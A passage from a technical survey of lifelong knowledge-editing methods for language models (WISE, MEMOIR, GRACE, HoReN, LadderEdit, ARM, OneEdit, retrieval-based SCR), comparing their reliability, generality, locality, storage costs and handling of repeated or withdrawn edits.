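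Edits that use different combinations of adapters still share most of their weights with many other edits. Each edit uses half of the adapters, so after 1,000 edits each adapter has trained on about 500 edits. Two random edits have half their adapters in common.

ELDER still did well when Li and colleagues compared it with older methods. They applied 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-2-7B with each method, then measured the edited model's average score on eight general tasks, such as arithmetic and summarization.

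| Method | Reliability | Generality | General tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.3% | 0.4% | 32.1 |
| T-Patcher | 62.9% | 48.4% | 1.1 |
| MELO | 64.6% | 42.9% | 29.9 |
| GRACE | 89.5% | 0.5% | 32.7 |
| ELDER | 94.0% | 90.2% | 32.3 |

The unedited model scores almost zero, so this test gives little or no credit for partly correct answers. But the generality scores may be too high, because the editing data appear to include some rephrasings of each question. Li and colleagues also extended the run to 4,000 edits and report that reliability stayed high without new adapters.

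T-Patcher's score of 1.1 on general tasks agrees with the damage that Chen, Zhang and colleagues found.

ELDER's rule for leaving other questions alone is harder to understand. For each edit, it saves a 24-bit code, with one bit per adapter, that shows which 12 adapters the edit uses. It turns the adapters on for a new question only if the question's code differs from some saved code in fewer than 12 bits. But the codes for two random sets of 12 adapters differ in 12 bits on average, and in fewer than 12 about 36% of the time. If the saved codes were random, a new question would match at least one of ten edits about 99% of the time, and with 1,000 edits the rule would reject almost nothing.

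The real codes must therefore be far from random, or the adapters must do little harm to ordinary text. Li and colleagues plotted the codes of five edited facts, their rephrasings and 20 unrelated questions. The unrelated questions formed a separate group, but five facts are too few to show whether the separation would hold after thousands of edits.

### One side memory for all edits

A single extra matrix can also serve every edit. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) copies the down-projection matrix V of one layer and trains only the copy, called the side memory. The side memory is like one SCEN expert shared by all edits.

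WISE first divides the edits into groups. Each group i gets its own temporary copy Sᵢ and a random mask Mᵢ, which marks the weights that the group may change. In the main experiments there are two groups, and each mask covers 20% of the weights. The update rule is

Sᵢ ← Sᵢ − η(Mᵢ ⊙ gᵢ)

where gᵢ is the gradient, η is the learning rate and ⊙ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. Where the mask is zero, the weight stays as it was. WISE then merges the copies into one side memory S:

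S = V + Ties(S₁ − V, S₂ − V)

Ties is an existing method for combining changes to a model. It drops the smallest changes, chooses whether each weight's combined change should be positive or negative, and averages the changes that have that sign. If only one group changed a weight, for example by +0.3, Ties keeps that change in full. If one group changed it by +0.3 and the other by +0.1, the result is +0.2, which differs from what either group trained. If the changes were +0.3 and −0.1, the result is +0.3, and Ties discards the second group's change.

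Two random 20% masks share 20% × 20% = 4% of the weights. On Llama-2-7B, that is 1.8 million of the matrix's 45 million weights, or a fifth of what each group trains. Wang and colleagues tried other settings and found that WISE worked best when about 3% of the weights belonged to every mask. They suggest that a small overlap helps align the copies when the copies are merged. The masks only separate groups of edits, so 500 edits in the same group all train the same 9 million weights.

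WISE needs no record of individual edits to decide when to use the side memory. It measures how much the side memory would change the layer's output for an intermediate vector u:

Δ(u) = |u·(S − V)|

The layer uses S if Δ is above a threshold ε, and V otherwise. The threshold is the lowest Δ that any edit has produced.

Training pushes Δ above 20 for edited questions and below 5 for unrelated ones. These are true margins, unlike the constants in T-Patcher and SCEN. On zsRE, almost all unrelated questions stayed below 10. But the threshold can only fall as edits arrive, so one edit with a weak response loosens the test for every question.

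Protecting other answers made WISE's edits less successful. After 1,000 edits to Llama-2-7B, WISE had 77% reliability, 72% generality and 100% locality. When Wang and colleagues removed the loss that separates edited from unrelated questions, reliability rose to 84% and generality to 79%, but locality fell to 72%.

These reliability scores probably include credit for individual tokens, because the unedited model already scores 36% on the same questions.

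| Edits (WISE on Llama-2-7B, zsRE) | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| 10 | 94% | 88% | 100% |
| 100 | 90% | 81% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 72% | 100% |

The model also retains longer texts less well as edits accumulate. In the test with corrected biographies, the perplexity of the edited text rose from 1.14 after 100 edits to 3.12 after 600.

WISE can instead keep several side memories and use the one with the largest Δ, but then the store grows again. With 3,000 edits, the average of reliability, generality and locality was 73% for this version and 71% for the merged one. Wang and colleagues also tested an ideal version that always chose the right side memory. Its average was 82%, so better selection could recover up to nine points. Even the ideal version had only 75% reliability, so the rest of the loss comes from storing the edits.

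### A different set of rows for each edit

MEMOIR also adds one matrix, but gives every edit its own part of it. The matrix R has the same shape as V and starts at zero. For an intermediate vector u, the layer's output becomes

u·V + (m ⊙ u)·R

where the mask m consists of zeros and ones. A zero in the mask removes one entry of u, so the matching row of R has no effect on the output and receives no gradient. Each edit thus writes only to the rows that its mask selects. (*MEMOIR* writes the matrix the other way round and calls these columns.)

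MEMOIR computes the mask from the question. It averages u over the question's tokens, subtracts the average for 100 unrelated prompts, and marks the largest entries. On Llama-3-8B it marks 4,096 of 14,336, or 29%. It then shuffles the marks with the same permutation for every question, so similar questions still get similar masks, but the marks fall on less active rows. Without the shuffle, most edits would write to the few rows with the strongest activations.

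MEMOIR saves each edit's mask. For a new question, it finds the saved mask that shares the most marks with the question's own mask. If they share at least 40% of their marks, the model answers with the saved mask, so a rephrased question uses exactly the rows that the original edit wrote. Otherwise, MEMOIR switches R off. The 40% threshold is above the 29% that two random masks of this size would share.

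Leaving out this step and using each question's own mask lowered generality after 1,000 edits from 85% to 77%, and locality from 100% to 68%. This drop in locality makes the perfect locality of MEMoE and LEMoE, which never switch their experts off, even more surprising.

*MEMOIR* compares the method with WISE and GRACE on Llama-3-8B. Each cell shows reliability, generality and locality on zsRE.

| Edits | WISE | GRACE | MEMOIR |
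|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 / 84 / 100 | 100 / 46 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| 100 | 62 / 60 / 100 | 100 / 39 / 100 | 96 / 89 / 100 |
| 1,000 | 66 / 64 / 100 | 100 / 37 / 100 | 94 / 85 / 100 |
| 7,000 | 59 / 57 / 100 | 100 / 31 / 100 | 92 / 85 / 99 |
| 15,000 | 43 / 41 / 100 | 99 / 28 / 100 | 87 / 78 / 98 |

GRACE loses almost no edits but again misses most rephrasings. MEMOIR recognizes far more rephrasings but slowly loses edits. After 1,000 edits, its accuracy on the first 100 was still about 90%.

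The comparison is probably unfair to WISE. On Llama-3-8B, the researchers kept WISE's settings for Llama-2-7B but cut its training from 70 steps per edit to 30. They made the same cut for MEMOIR, but WISE already scored only 62% after 100 edits, compared with 90% on Llama-2-7B. On Llama-2-7B, where WISE's results come from its own developers, MEMOIR still led after 1,000 edits, with 97% reliability and 90% generality compared with WISE's 77% and 72%.

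Locality is close to perfect for both, but only on zsRE's usual search queries, not on questions that resemble the edited ones.

### How much do two edits overlap?

Suppose each edit writes to a random share p of the rows. The second edit writes to each of the first edit's rows with probability p, so the two edits share p² of all the rows. After n further edits, a given row from the first edit is still untouched with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For Llama-3-8B's 14,336 rows, this gives the following numbers.

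| Share of rows per edit | Rows per edit | Rows shared by two edits | Untouched after 10 more edits | Untouched after 100 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 717 | 36 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 29% (MEMOIR) | 4,096 | 1,170 | 3.5% | None |

Two edits that each write to 5% of the rows share few rows, but after 1,000 such edits the average row has been written 50 times. In MEMOIR, the average is 286 times after 1,000 edits and about 4,300 after 15,000. Later edits overwrite every row of an early edit many times, so keeping edits in separate places can't explain MEMOIR's success.

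A simplified calculation shows what the masks do achieve. One step of gradient descent on edit i adds a multiple of the masked vector mᵢ ⊙ uᵢ to R, combined with a vector eᵢ that points toward the right answer. When the question of edit k arrives later, the change made by edit i adds this to the output:

[(mₖ ⊙ uₖ)·(mᵢ ⊙ uᵢ)] eᵢ

Only rows in both masks contribute. For edit k's own change, the number in brackets is about p|uₖ|², because a fraction p of the rows are in its mask. For another edit i, it is about p²(uₖ·uᵢ). If the two vectors have equal length and cosine similarity c, the interference is therefore p·c times as strong as the edit's own effect.

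With c = 0.5, each of the other edits would interfere at 50% strength if it wrote to the whole matrix, about 14% with MEMOIR's masks and 2.5% with 5% masks. These contributions partly cancel when the edits' vectors eᵢ point in different directions, and each new edit trains with the older ones already in place. Interference still builds up as edits accumulate, which fits MEMOIR's slow decline.

Smaller masks would reduce the interference further, but would leave fewer weights for each edit. In tests of different sizes, small masks lowered accuracy and matched questions less well. Large masks caused more overwriting and made the saved masks too similar to tell apart.

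Real masks also aren't random, because MEMOIR must give similar questions similar masks to recognize rephrasings. Edits about easily confused facts, such as the capitals of Namibia and Botswana, therefore probably share many more rows than two random edits, which leaves less separate space for each. Their vectors are also more alike.

### What still grows

The next table shows the estimated storage each method would need on Llama-2-7B at 16-bit precision. The estimates assume that each MEMoE and LEMoE expert is as large as the two feed-forward matrices beside it, and that MELO uses its settings for GPT-2 XL with 100 edits per batch and vectors of length 4,096.

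| Method | What grows with the edits | 1,000 edits | 100,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCEN, for comparison | An expert per edit | 90 GB | 9 TB |
| LEMoE | An expert per 200 edits | 0.9 GB | 90 GB |
| MEMoE | Nothing | 0.7 GB | 0.7 GB |
| MELO | A vector per edit, a slice per batch | 9 MB | 0.9 GB |
| MEMOIR | A mask per edit (1.4 KB) | 92 MB | 0.2 GB |
| WISE, merged | Nothing | 90 MB | 90 MB |
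| ELDER | A code per edit (3 bytes) | 6 MB | 7 MB |

ELDER's adapters and routers have about 3.2 million weights on Llama-2-7B and 1.6 million on GPT-2 XL. The paper's table swaps these two numbers, apparently by mistake.

The last column shows only storage size. None of these methods has results for 100,000 edits, so a 90 MB store might hold mostly edits that no longer work. MEMoE and the merged version of WISE keep no record of individual edits, and both had lost many edits after 1,000. ELDER and MEMOIR, which store a few bytes or a kilobyte for each edit, retained more. The link between keeping records and retaining edits may be partly a coincidence, since the methods differ in many other ways.

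A shared store also adds little to the time a model takes to answer. The merged version of WISE slowed Llama-2-7B by a constant 3% or so, and ELDER slowed it by about the same after 1,000 edits. Batches are easier to handle than with SCEN, because a batch of 32 questions needs at most two versions of the matrix in WISE, and in MEMOIR all 32 use the same R with different masks.

Removing an edit is harder when edits share experts or memory. An operator can delete a SCEN expert or a RASE entry and get the old answer back. In MEMOIR, deleting a saved mask stops the model from selecting that edit, but the edit's changes remain in rows that other edits use. WISE and MEMoE have no separate part for each edit that an operator could delete, so the operator would have to train a new edit over the old one or rebuild the store from the remaining edits.

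## Can a store with one entry per edit reach tens of thousands of edits?

Giving each edit its own entry keeps edits from interfering with each other, as they can in a shared store, but the store grows with every edit. Newer methods limit this growth by storing two vectors per edit instead of a matrix. One has held 50,000 edits to Llama-3.1-8B in a store that works out to less than 2 GB. At that size, storage is less of a problem than telling a question whose answer was edited from a similar one, or handling facts that change more than once.

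### GRACE: a key, a value and a radius

*Aging with GRACE* (2022) introduced the design that several of these methods build on. GRACE works at one layer of a frozen model, and each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the layer's input vector for the edited question. The value is a vector trained to produce the right answer when it replaces the layer's output. The radius is how far a question's input vector can be from the key and still trigger the replacement.

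When a new edit arrives, GRACE finds the nearest existing key and does one of three things:

- If the key is too far away, GRACE adds a new entry with a standard starting radius.
- If the key is close and its entry gives the same answer, GRACE widens that entry's radius and adds nothing. A second phrasing of the Namibia question therefore needs no extra storage.
- If the key is close but its entry gives a different answer, GRACE shrinks the old radius and adds a new entry beside it.

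In *HoReN*, Fang, Xie and Ran (2026) tested GRACE on four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and up to 1,000 zsRE edits. Locality was 100% throughout, but generality was only 1% to 6%.

Other papers report much higher generality. On Llama-3-8B, *LadderEdit* reports 34% to 39%, while Fang and colleagues found 1% to 2%. Most of the gap is probably due to scoring, because Fang and colleagues let the model write its own answer, which is a harder test than the token-by-token ones described earlier. In the *ELDER* test, which is similarly strict, GRACE's generality was 0.5%.

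The radius matters too. Fang and colleagues started it at 1, while the SCEN experiments, which found much higher generality, used 3.0.

### HoReN: comparing directions

HoReN keeps GRACE's keys and values but changes how it matches a question to an entry. GRACE measures the distance between the question's vector and a key, which depends on their lengths as well as their directions. Suppose the key for the Namibia question has length 10, and a rephrasing produces a vector in the same direction with length 13. The distance is 3, so a radius of 1 excludes the rephrasing.

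Fang and colleagues argue that a vector's direction encodes the meaning of the prompt, while its length mostly reflects wording and other incidental features. HoReN therefore scales every key and every question vector to length 1 and compares them by cosine similarity. The question vector is an average over the last part of the question, usually the last 60% of its tokens.

Before looking for a match, HoReN moves the question vector slightly toward the stored keys. The idea comes from Hopfield networks, a type of memory in which stored patterns attract similar inputs. If q is the question vector and kᵢ is a key, the step is

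pᵢ = exp(20 q·kᵢ) / sum over all keys of exp(20 q·kⱼ)

t = p₁k₁ + p₂k₂ + …, scaled to length 1

q′ = 0.9q + 0.1t, scaled to length 1

The weights pᵢ add up to 1 and are much larger for the most similar keys. A key with a similarity of 0.82 gets about 55 times the weight of one at 0.62. Because of the factor of 0.1, the question moves only a small part of the way toward t.

HoReN then picks the key most similar to q′. If the similarity is above a threshold (0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B), HoReN adds that entry's value to the layer's output at the last token of the question. Otherwise, the model runs unchanged.

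For example, suppose a rephrasing of the Namibia question has a similarity of 0.82 to its own key, and that key gets nearly all the weight. The step raises the similarity to 0.852, just enough to pass.

HoReN stores each new key as it was before this step. If it stored the moved version, every new key would shift toward the existing ones, and the keys would gradually become harder to tell apart.

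Fang and colleagues measured the effect of each change on Llama-3.1-8B after 1,000 edits. Generality was 7% with matching by distance, 33% with matching by direction, and 93% with the step added. Reliability and locality stayed at 99% or higher.

The last increase is surprisingly large for such a small movement. With a factor of 0.1, the step can turn a vector by at most 6.4 degrees, so no question with an initial similarity below about 0.79 can reach 0.85. Most of the rephrasings that the step recovered must therefore have started between 0.79 and 0.85. A lower threshold might also have recovered many of them. The experiment kept the threshold fixed, so it doesn't show how much of the gain requires the step.

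### Why HoReN takes only one step

Repeating the step would eventually make unrelated questions match a key, and the model would then apply an irrelevant edit. Suppose a question has a similarity of 0.50 to its nearest key, and each step moves it toward that key. The similarity rises to 0.58 after one step, 0.64 after two and 0.86 after seven, which is above the threshold.

Fang and colleagues prove a related result for the standard Hopfield update, which has no damping and doesn't rescale the vectors. Each update never raises an energy function, and the question vector converges to a weighted average of the stored keys from any starting point. When the weighting is sharp, that average usually lies close to a single key.

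The proof doesn't show how quickly HoReN's damped version would fail, or that every question would end up close enough to one key to pass the threshold. The evidence for that comes from experiments, in which locality on Llama-3.1-8B was about 95% with two steps, 60% with four and 7% with eight or more.

The step also depends on scaling the vectors. When Fang and colleagues applied it to unscaled vectors, locality was 8% or lower even with a single step.

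### The test with 50,000 edits

In the longest test, Fang and colleagues drew 50,000 edits from 75,658 zsRE examples and applied them to Llama-3.1-8B one after another. At the end, reliability was about 99%, generality was above 91%, and locality had fallen from 100% to 89%. The scores give credit for partly correct answers, but the model has to generate each answer without being given the correct preceding tokens.

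The table shows reliability, generality and locality on the same model for up to 10,000 edits. WISE, described earlier, trains all edits into one extra matrix.

| Edits | GRACE | WISE | HoReN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99 / 5 / 100 | 62 / 59 / 99 | 99 / 93 / 99 |
| 5,000 | 99 / 5 / 100 | 40 / 37 / 98 | 99 / 92 / 96 |
| 10,000 | 99 / 6 / 100 | 37 / 36 / 98 | 99 / 92 / 96 |

HoReN's edits don't degrade, because it never changes a value after training it. Its weakness is false matches, which, as in SCEN, are the only way an edit can change an unrelated answer. A locality of 89% therefore means that at least 11% of the unrelated questions received an edit meant for another question.

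The unrelated questions in zsRE are also easy to tell apart from the edited ones. WikiBigEdit, a dataset built from Wikidata facts, tests locality with questions about the same subjects as the edits. There, HoReN's locality was 68% after 500 edits and 63% after 3,000, and its generality was about 75%. Correcting one fact about Namibia can thus be expected to damage some of the model's other answers about Namibia. Most of that damage was already present at 500 edits, so it comes more from the similarity of the questions than from the size of the store.

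Two other facts limit what the 50,000-edit test can show. HoReN's generality was only 66% after 10,000 edits on GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model. Fang and colleagues attribute this to having to attach HoReN to an attention layer in that model. They also didn't compare HoReN with MEMOIR, the strongest of the shared stores.

### What HoReN costs

On Llama-3.1-8B, HoReN's values add 4,096 parameters per edit, or about 4.1 million per 1,000 edits. WISE adds a fixed 58.7 million, the size of one down-projection matrix. Fang and colleagues conclude that HoReN adds fewer parameters than WISE until about 14,000 to 15,000 edits. Their count leaves out HoReN's keys, which they say would roughly double its total.

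The keys may be larger than that, because HoReN is attached to a down-projection matrix whose input on this model has 14,336 entries. If the keys have the same length, each is 3.5 times as large as a value.

| What the count includes | Numbers per edit | Overtakes WISE after | Size at 50,000 edits (16-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values only | 4,096 | 14,300 edits | 0.4 GB |
| Values and keys of equal length | 8,192 | 7,200 edits | 0.8 GB |
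| Values and keys of length 14,336 | 18,432 | 3,200 edits | 1.8 GB |

Even the largest figure is small compared with the model's own 16 GB. SCEN's experts for 50,000 edits to this model would need almost 6 TB. The point at which HoReN overtakes WISE also matters little in practice, because after 1,000 edits WISE had lost more than a third of them.

Answering a query with 1,000 edits on Llama-3.1-8B took 100 milliseconds with HoReN or GRACE, compared with 30 with WISE. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the times were 330 and 80 milliseconds. The search can't explain the difference, because comparing a question with 1,000 keys takes at most 14 million multiplications, while the model performs about 8 billion for each token. The delay probably comes from how the software performs the lookup, so a better implementation might remove most of it.

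Training an edit took 1.7 seconds on the smaller model, about the same as with GRACE and WISE.

### LadderEdit: compressing each adapter

*LadderEdit* stores a compressed LoRA adapter for each edit. It first trains a rank-8 adapter with about 5 million parameters, which is far larger than a pair of vectors. It then uses singular value decomposition to split each of the adapter's weight changes into eight rank-1 parts, and it can keep any number of these, starting with the largest.

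LadderEdit chooses how many parts to keep by testing the compressed adapter on the edited question, some rephrasings and some unrelated questions. If the adapter fails, LadderEdit adds the next part and tests again. On Llama-3-8B with 1,000 zsRE edits, 79% of the adapters needed only rank 1, 16% needed rank 2, and fewer than 5% needed more.

One edit that needed rank 2 was about the footballer Stanislav Romanov, whose team should be Spartak Myjava. The model answered "FC Spartak Mytishchi" at rank 1 and gave the right club at rank 2.

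In about 4% of zsRE edits, the compressed rank-1 adapter passed the test and the full adapter failed. But an output can pass even if it also contains a wrong answer. In one of these cases, the right answer was "architect", the full adapter produced "archaeologist", and the compressed one produced both words.

Compression reduced storage for 10,000 edits from 101 GB to 19 GB, a factor of 5.2. *LadderEdit* also reports a factor of about 12 at 50,000 edits. Lowering the rank can't account for all of that, because it cuts each edit from rank 8 to rank 1 at most, which saves a factor of eight.

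The published rule for guessing the first rank to test also doesn't fit the results. For each rank, it takes the share of the adapter that compression would discard and divides it by the margin by which the full adapter passes the test. It then picks the lowest rank for which the result is below 0.05. Compressing to rank 1 discards about 45% on average and the margin can't exceed 1, so the rule as printed would almost never start at rank 1. The software presumably uses a different scale.

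Storing a compressed version of every edit works much better than storing only a few edits in full. On zsRE, a store that kept 91 of 512 full adapters and dropped the rest for lack of space scored 0.42 on a combined measure of the three criteria. Rank-1 versions of all 512 scored 0.77 in less space, and LadderEdit's mixture of ranks scored 0.87 in the same space as the 91 full adapters.

### Did LadderEdit have to find the right edit?

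In LadderEdit's main tests, every question was matched to its edit in advance, including the rephrasings and the unrelated questions, so LadderEdit didn't have to select an edit. This was meant to isolate the effect of compression, and the uncompressed adapters had the same advantage.

After 50,000 WikiBigEdit edits on Qwen2.5-7B, LadderEdit reached 75% reliability, 84% generality and 98% locality. But the adapters don't affect each other, so one that works alone works equally well among 50,000 if the test always supplies the right one. The experiment therefore shows that most compressed adapters still work, but not that a system could find the right one, which is where HoReN and RASE make most of their mistakes.

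A smaller experiment, with 1,000 zsRE edits on Llama-3-8B, did include selection, using three text retrievers to pick the adapter. The average of the three scores fell from 95% to 92% with Contriever, 91% with E5-large and 88% with an untrained MPNet. Generality fell from 91% to between 81% and 86%. The researchers report no such test at 10,000 or 50,000 edits, where the retriever would have to pick the right adapter from among many more similar entries.

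It's also unclear whether short factual answers need an adapter. When Fang and colleagues replaced HoReN's value vectors with rank-4 LoRA adapters, the scores changed by no more than one point and the values took up eight times as much space. A compressed LadderEdit entry averages about 1.9 MB, while a HoReN value takes up 8 KB. Longer answers might justify the extra space, but *LadderEdit* tested its adapters only on short ones.

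### When a fact changes twice

Most tests edit each fact once, but an operator may have to correct the same fact every year. The answer to "Which team is the NBA champion?" was "Lakers" in 2020 and "Celtics" in 2024. The store has to return the newer answer, and keeping a separate entry for each edit doesn't ensure that.

RASE would merge the two edits, but it has no stated rule for conflicting answers. HoReN adds a second entry and keeps the first. If the two questions have the same wording, their keys are identical, because the layers below the store never change. Both entries then get the same score, and the answer depends on how the software breaks the tie. If the wordings differ, a user may get the old or the new champion depending on how they phrase the question. Fang and colleagues leave such conflicts to future work.

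SCEN has a similar problem when the same question is edited twice. The two indexing neurons receive the same vector, and nothing in the training makes the newer one score higher. T-Patcher is safer for the exact question because the new patch can be trained to outweigh the old one, but a rephrasing may activate the two patches in different proportions and still produce the old answer.

In *Serial Lifelong Editing via Mixture of Knowledge Experts*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested repeated edits to the answer for the same question. They had GPT-4o write alternative answers to zsRE questions, removed the unsuitable ones by hand and kept eight per question. They then edited Llama-2-7B's answer to each of 125 questions eight times and checked whether the model gave the latest one.

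Their own method, ARM, uses a few experts that many edits share. When an edit arrives, ARM checks which expert responds more strongly to the question than to an unrelated one. A strong response suggests that the expert already holds an older answer, so ARM trains that expert to overwrite it with the new one. If no expert responds strongly, ARM picks one at random. It also trains a router to send later questions to the chosen expert.

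The table compares this test with an ordinary run of 1,000 different facts. Each cell shows reliability, generality and locality.

| Method (Llama-2-7B, zsRE) | 1,000 facts, one edit each | 125 facts, eight edits each |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 98 / 0 / 100 | 1 / 1 / 100 |
| WISE, merged | 77 / 70 / 100 | 68 / 65 / 100 |
| WISE, separate memories | 81 / 71 / 100 | 67 / 62 / 100 |
| ARM | 83 / 74 / 100 | 85 / 74 / 100 |

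GRACE goes from the best reliability to almost zero. If it had returned one of the eight answers at random, it would have scored about 12%, so it must have consistently returned an older answer or none. This would be expected if the software resolves ties in favor of the oldest entry.

ARM handles repeated edits best, but these edits still seem to use up its capacity. At the end of the run it needs to hold only 125 current answers, yet it scores about the same as with 1,000 different facts. A variant that combines the router with the experts' responses did better, with 95% reliability on the repeated edits and 85% on the different facts.

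GRACE doesn't always fail. In *OneEdit* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2024), two or three simulated users changed the same fact in turn, and GRACE gave the latest answer at least 96% of the time. That test used different models and datasets, and fewer changes per fact. The two papers don't give enough detail to tell whether those differences or the software caused the gap in results.

### Withdrawing an edit

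*OneEdit* avoids conflicts by removing the old edit before adding the new one. It keeps a knowledge graph, a list of facts in the form of subject, relation and object, alongside the edited model. A small language model turns a request such as "Change the President of the USA to Biden" into a fact in this form. If the graph already contains a different president, OneEdit removes the corresponding edit, updates the graph and then applies the new edit.

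OneEdit saves the parameters of every edit so that it can undo the edit later. With GRACE, these parameters are the stored vectors. With ROME, they are the changes to the weights, which OneEdit subtracts to reverse the edit. An operator can also use the saved parameters to restore an earlier answer without retraining or to remove a malicious edit.

Removing an edit is cleanest when nothing else depends on it, as with an unmerged RASE entry. Subtracting a ROME update is less clean because ROME computed later updates with that one still in the model. T-Patcher has the same problem if a later patch learned to compensate for the removed one.

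Merging edits into one entry saves space but makes it harder to withdraw just one of them. If GRACE widened an entry's radius to cover a second edit with the same answer, deleting the entry removes both edits. The same applies to RASE's merged entries.

The OneEdit experiments measured whether the newest answer worked, but they didn't separately test withdrawing an edit. A direct test would delete an edit, then check that the model's previous answer returned and that the other edits still worked. OneEdit also depends on recognizing when two requests concern the same fact. Zhang and colleagues name errors in this step and gaps in the graph as the system's main limits.

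### Emptying the store

Huang and colleagues recommend periodic retraining for T-Patcher, which would also limit the store's growth. The operator fine-tunes the model on the accumulated mistakes and then deletes the patches, so the store never holds more than one period's edits.

MEMoE provides some support for training on many corrections together, since it kept far more edits that way than when it learned them in small batches. But fine-tuning also damages other answers, which patches were meant to avoid, and an operator would have to mix in earlier training data to limit the damage. T-Patcher's published scores all describe the patched model, so they don't show how many corrections would remain after fine-tuning.

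The operator would also have to empty the whole store at once. Fine-tuning changes the vectors inside the model, so the keys that T-Patcher, SCEN, GRACE and HoReN compare with them may no longer match. RASE's search would still work because its encoders are separate, but its stored changes were trained for the old weights. Any correction that fine-tuning failed to teach would need a new entry, so the operator should keep the text of every question and answer, as RASE already does.

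Outdated entries stay in the store until someone empties it. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* criticizes T-Patcher, GRACE and similar methods for this, but doesn't test how much harm the entries do. They take up little space when each is a few kilobytes. A more serious risk is that the store returns an outdated answer, as GRACE did in ARM's test. Separate entries make such an answer easy to delete once someone has identified it, but of these systems, only OneEdit's graph provides a way to find outdated entries.

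## Is it better to store text or to change the weights?

Stored text has given better results than the editors tested beside it for short facts and with a model that follows instructions well. The operator keeps the corrected fact as a sentence and adds it to the prompt when a matching question arrives. Changing the weights needs no store. One editor that works this way has made two million edits to a single model, though at least a sixth of them don't work.

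### Why not put the sentence in the prompt?

The sentence "The capital of Namibia is Windhoek." takes up 35 bytes. Adding a few alternative phrasings and a date might increase that to a few hundred bytes, and an embedding for retrieving the entry adds about 1.5 KB. Five T-Patcher patches for Llama-2-7B take up 82 KB.

RASE already does nearly everything needed to store facts as text, and its "+Pt" variant puts the description of the fact in the prompt, without the answer. If the prompt also included the answer, a model that is good at using text in its prompt wouldn't need the patches. But the models in the T-Patcher and RASE experiments were mostly small ones from before instruction training became common, and BERT-base could only label claims. Adding parameters made more sense for them than it does for a current chat model.

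*Knowledge Updating?* (He, Song and Sun, 2025) tests a method that stores text, called Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR). A retriever, Contriever, finds the stored sentences most similar to the question. The language model reads them with the question and either picks the best match or replies that none is relevant. If it picks one, it answers the question with that sentence in the prompt. Otherwise, it answers from its own knowledge.

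The reading step checks whether an edit applies to the question, as ChatGPT did for RASE. One test edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria. A question about DiCaprio's mother is very similar to that sentence, so a similarity threshold could easily let the edit through, but a model that reads both can tell them apart. RASE can run the same check before inserting patches, but the patches then add little because a model has already read the answer.

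He et al. compared SCR with ten editors on 839 false facts based on Wikidata and 1,301 zsRE edits. Each editor made all its edits one after another before being tested. An answer counted as correct if it appeared in the model's first 30 tokens. Each cell shows reliability, generality, locality and portability. Portability here covers other names for the subject and facts that follow from the edit, such as the currency of DiCaprio's new country.

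| Method (Llama-3.1-8B) | 839 Wikidata edits | 1,301 zsRE edits |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 95 / 0 / 98 / 8 | 97 / 4 / 100 / 8 |
| WISE | 2 / 2 / 89 / 6 | 14 / 13 / 92 / 6 |
| AlphaEdit | 59 / 42 / 17 / 14 | 77 / 65 / 76 / 14 |
| SCR | 92 / 84 / 98 / 35 | 79 / 67 / 99 / 41 |

SCR is the only method that does reasonably well on both rephrasings and unrelated questions in both tests. It also leads in portability (accuracy on facts that follow from an edit), which is just as important because most editors that store parameters do badly on it. A sentence in the prompt passes through every layer, so the model can combine it with other information in its weights.

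However, the ten editors were weaker competition than they seem. They don't include T-Patcher, SCEN, RASE or the newer HoReN and MEMOIR, and some of them probably ran with unsuitable settings. WISE had 31% reliability on the Wikidata edits with Llama-2-7B but only 2% with Llama-3.1-8B. AlphaEdit scored zero on Llama-2-7B after just ten edits, which He et al. attribute to settings tuned for Llama-3.

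SCR also depends on the model's reading comprehension. With Llama-2-7B, it answered only 52% of the 839 edited questions correctly, although the store contained every answer. With Llama-3.1-8B and the same retriever, it answered 92% correctly, so Llama-2 must often have rejected the right sentence or failed to use it. Selecting the right sentence also gets harder as the store grows. On zsRE with Llama-3.1-8B, generality fell from 81% with 100 edits to 67% with all 1,301.

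The same study timed the ten editors on Llama-2-7B.

| Editor | What it does | Seconds per edit | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | Predicts a weight change with a second network | 0.3 | 1.56 |
| FT-L | Fine-tunes one feed-forward layer | 2.7 | 1.67 |
| GRACE | Stores a vector for each edit | 4.3 | 1.65 |
| MEMIT | Changes weights in several layers | 9.7 | 1.66 |
| PMET | Refines MEMIT by also modeling attention | 11.4 | 1.67 |
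| ROME | Changes one weight matrix | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| RECT | Keeps only the largest of ROME's changes | 13.6 | 1.69 |
| AlphaEdit | Restricts the direction of the change | 16.1 | 1.78 |
| AdaLoRA | Trains LoRA adapters of varying rank | 19.4 | 2.20 |
| WISE | Trains a side memory | 21.2 | 1.70 |

Nine of the ten methods answer within about 0.2 seconds of one another. GRACE shows no slowdown here, which supports the view that its delays in other tests came from the software. The comparison has no timings for SCR. Adding a fact to SCR requires computing an embedding but no training, though each answer can take two runs of the language model instead of one.

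### Half a million changes from Wikidata

The longest test of stored text uses real changes to facts. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) compared snapshots of Wikidata from February to July 2024 and turned the differences into 506,035 question-answer pairs. They split this dataset, WikiBigEdit, into eight chronological batches.

Their retrieval system stores each question with its answer and puts the two most similar pairs in front of a new question. They compared it with ROME, a corrected version of ROME, MEMIT, WISE and ordinary fine-tuning of a LoRA adapter. They also tested fine-tuning with what they call merging, where they moved the weights only a quarter of the way toward the newly trained ones after each batch. The next table gives average accuracy over the eight batches for Llama-3-8B.

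| Method | Edited questions | Rephrasings | Two-step questions | Related questions that should not change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 47% | 44% | 44% | 47% |
| Retrieved text | 99% | 86% | 50% | 56% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 63% | 56% | 43% | 46% |
| LoRA with merging | 65% | 60% | 48% | 58% |

The scores apparently give credit for partly correct answers, since the base model scores 47% on a dataset where the tested models fail to solve about 82% of the questions. Retrieved text also raises accuracy on questions whose answers did not change, perhaps because the example pairs show the model what kind of answer to give.

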